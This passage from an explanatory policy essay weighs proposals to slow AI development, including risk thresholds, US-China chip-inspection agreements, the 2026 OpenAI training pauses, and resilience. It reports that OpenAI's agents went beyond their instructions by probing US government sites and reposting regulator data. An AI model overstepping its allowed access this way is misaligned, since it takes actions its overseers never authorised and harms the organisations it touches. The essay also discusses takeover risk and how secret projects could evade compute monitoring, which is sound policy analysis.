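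A limit of 1% a month still allows a large total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. In its own example, the AI Futures Project accepts a risk of about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed, because it assumes the United States has to stay ahead of a China that doesn't slow down. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

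Paul Christiano, who has called for a pause, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. A 10% annual risk is about 0.9% a month for the whole industry, so this limit might let companies continue at a level of risk that Christiano thinks justifies stopping.

Nobody can measure the risks precisely. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is less flexible, but it is harder to abuse because it applies equally to all the leading companies.

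### When to slow down, and whether rivals would follow

Chan and colleagues don't name a single event that should trigger a slowdown. The AI Futures Project proposes slowing down aggressively by the time companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than stop using AI. In August 2026, its members disagreed about whether to start sooner, but all wanted to test moderate limits immediately. One reason to start sooner is that AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agreed it had reached this one.

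A common objection to slowing down is that China would carry on. The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so a slowdown would leave it less to copy. A slowdown might even increase the American lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

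Parrack says America has nine times as much computing power as China, and considers what would happen if China combined its resources while American companies stayed separate. If three companies shared the American total equally, each would still have about three times as much as all of China. With that margin, a temporary slowdown looks like an acceptable risk, though an indefinite one could still be dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone.

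### An agreement between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement with China to gain more time. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work. A series of alarming advances would convince the American government that it can't control AI while racing China. The US would then propose joint rules, and China would accept because it shares some of the same fears and would prefer a tie to losing.

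The agreement is supposed to work even if both sides want to cheat. They would inspect the few factories that make advanced AI chips, trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. It helps that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the technology to monitor the data centres would take one or two years to prepare.

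The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they would stop once AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep it in heavily guarded data centres and use it to solve the alignment problem. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would also publish the research done in training data centres. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the chips its rival had acquired since signing it.

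The usual objection to slowing AI is that it would delay benefits such as new medicines. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress under Plan A would still be extremely fast, with cures for many diseases and enormous economic growth during the 2030s. That pace depends on using brilliant but possibly misaligned AI safely on a huge scale, which nobody has yet done.

Going too slowly would also be dangerous, because agreements don't last forever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train dangerous AI on much less hardware, and stopping those improvements might require authoritarian measures. A long delay would also prolong dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

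Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Kaplan's later disclosure about training compute makes this estimate less reassuring. With 1.5% of the computing power the largest AI company may have by 2030, a project could do 10^26 operations in about 19 hours at perfect efficiency. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. Training one model isn't the same as producing an intelligence explosion, but a secret project could start with all the methods the plan makes public. backslashN notes that Plan A treats publishing them as safe because inspectors would monitor every large enough group of computers.

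The agreement would also create an overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that more and more companies and countries would gain the chips and software for a very fast intelligence explosion. If one of them started in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week. Fear of this could tempt others to start first.

The hardest problem may be getting the American and Chinese governments to agree. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that China would find Plan A attractive because it could catch up and gain access to American algorithms, and that Washington would reject the plan for the same reasons. If an agreement preserved America's lead, China would see it as an attempt to hold the country back. Better inspections can help rivals trust an agreement they both want, but can't resolve a dispute over how to divide power.

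*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter alternative, known as Plan S, in which countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they knew how to do so safely, which could take decades. It also sets out intermediate steps, on the assumption that countries won't agree to this soon. Plan S relies less than Plan A on highly capable AI to solve the alignment problem, but it would have to last longer, while the technology became easier to hide.

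| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who decides | How others would check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Evidence from reports and audits, with no fixed line | Governments | Auditors and oversight of data centres | Governments act too late or favour one company |
| AI Futures Project's US plan | AI able to replace a company's programmers, or earlier | The US government | Auditors inside companies | Companies hide research, or China catches up |
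| Plan A | Alarm about AI in Washington and Beijing | The United States and China | Chip tracking and mutual inspection | The agreement collapses, or a secret project succeeds |
| Pachocki's common limits | Models reaching an agreed loss | AI developers | Not settled | Progress continues through reinforcement learning |

### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and reports differed on how much training it covered. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described a partial pause, which is closer to OpenAI's own account.

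The second pause came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they copied public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop without a law or treaty. But OpenAI waited until something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

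In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. But Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China. His position leaves room for some of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend to prevent conflict, such as sharing incident reports, but not for a mandatory slowdown. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may give proposals like Amodei's a better chance,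 though the president can veto new laws.

### Preparing for a takeoff that nobody slows

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion while also trying to prevent or control one. They recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control of AI. If officials had only days to respond to AI progress, they would need to know in advance who could order a data centre to stop particular work. They could also use AI to respond faster, and run war games to find weaknesses in their plans before a crisis.

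The same preparations have to limit governments, which could abuse a power to halt research. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen the checks between branches of government, telling the public how government AI systems are supposed to behave, and possibly requiring those systems to obey the law. They also want citizens and independent organisations to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. These safeguards would help against misuse whether a takeoff was fast or slow.

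Some people think that preparing for the effects of AI should come before slowing it down. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, examines the argument behind the employees' statement. It finds evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It still supports some preparation now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to poorly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

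IFP recommends investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation, and it favors tighter export controls to extend America's lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that companies should go back to publishing more about how their models work, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. That would help outside researchers study safety, but it could also help rivals catch up.

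In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main aim of AI policy. They worry that restricting who can develop AI would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies.

Resilience has practical advantages over a slowdown. Countries can improve their computer security and stockpile medical equipment without their rivals' cooperation, and they don't need to agree on how fast a takeoff will be. These measures also don't give anyone the power to stop research. But resilience works best when people can recover from the harm and learn from it. It is much less useful against a misaligned system that has become too powerful to stop, so the case for prioritizing it is stronger for cyberattacks and epidemics than for an AI takeover.
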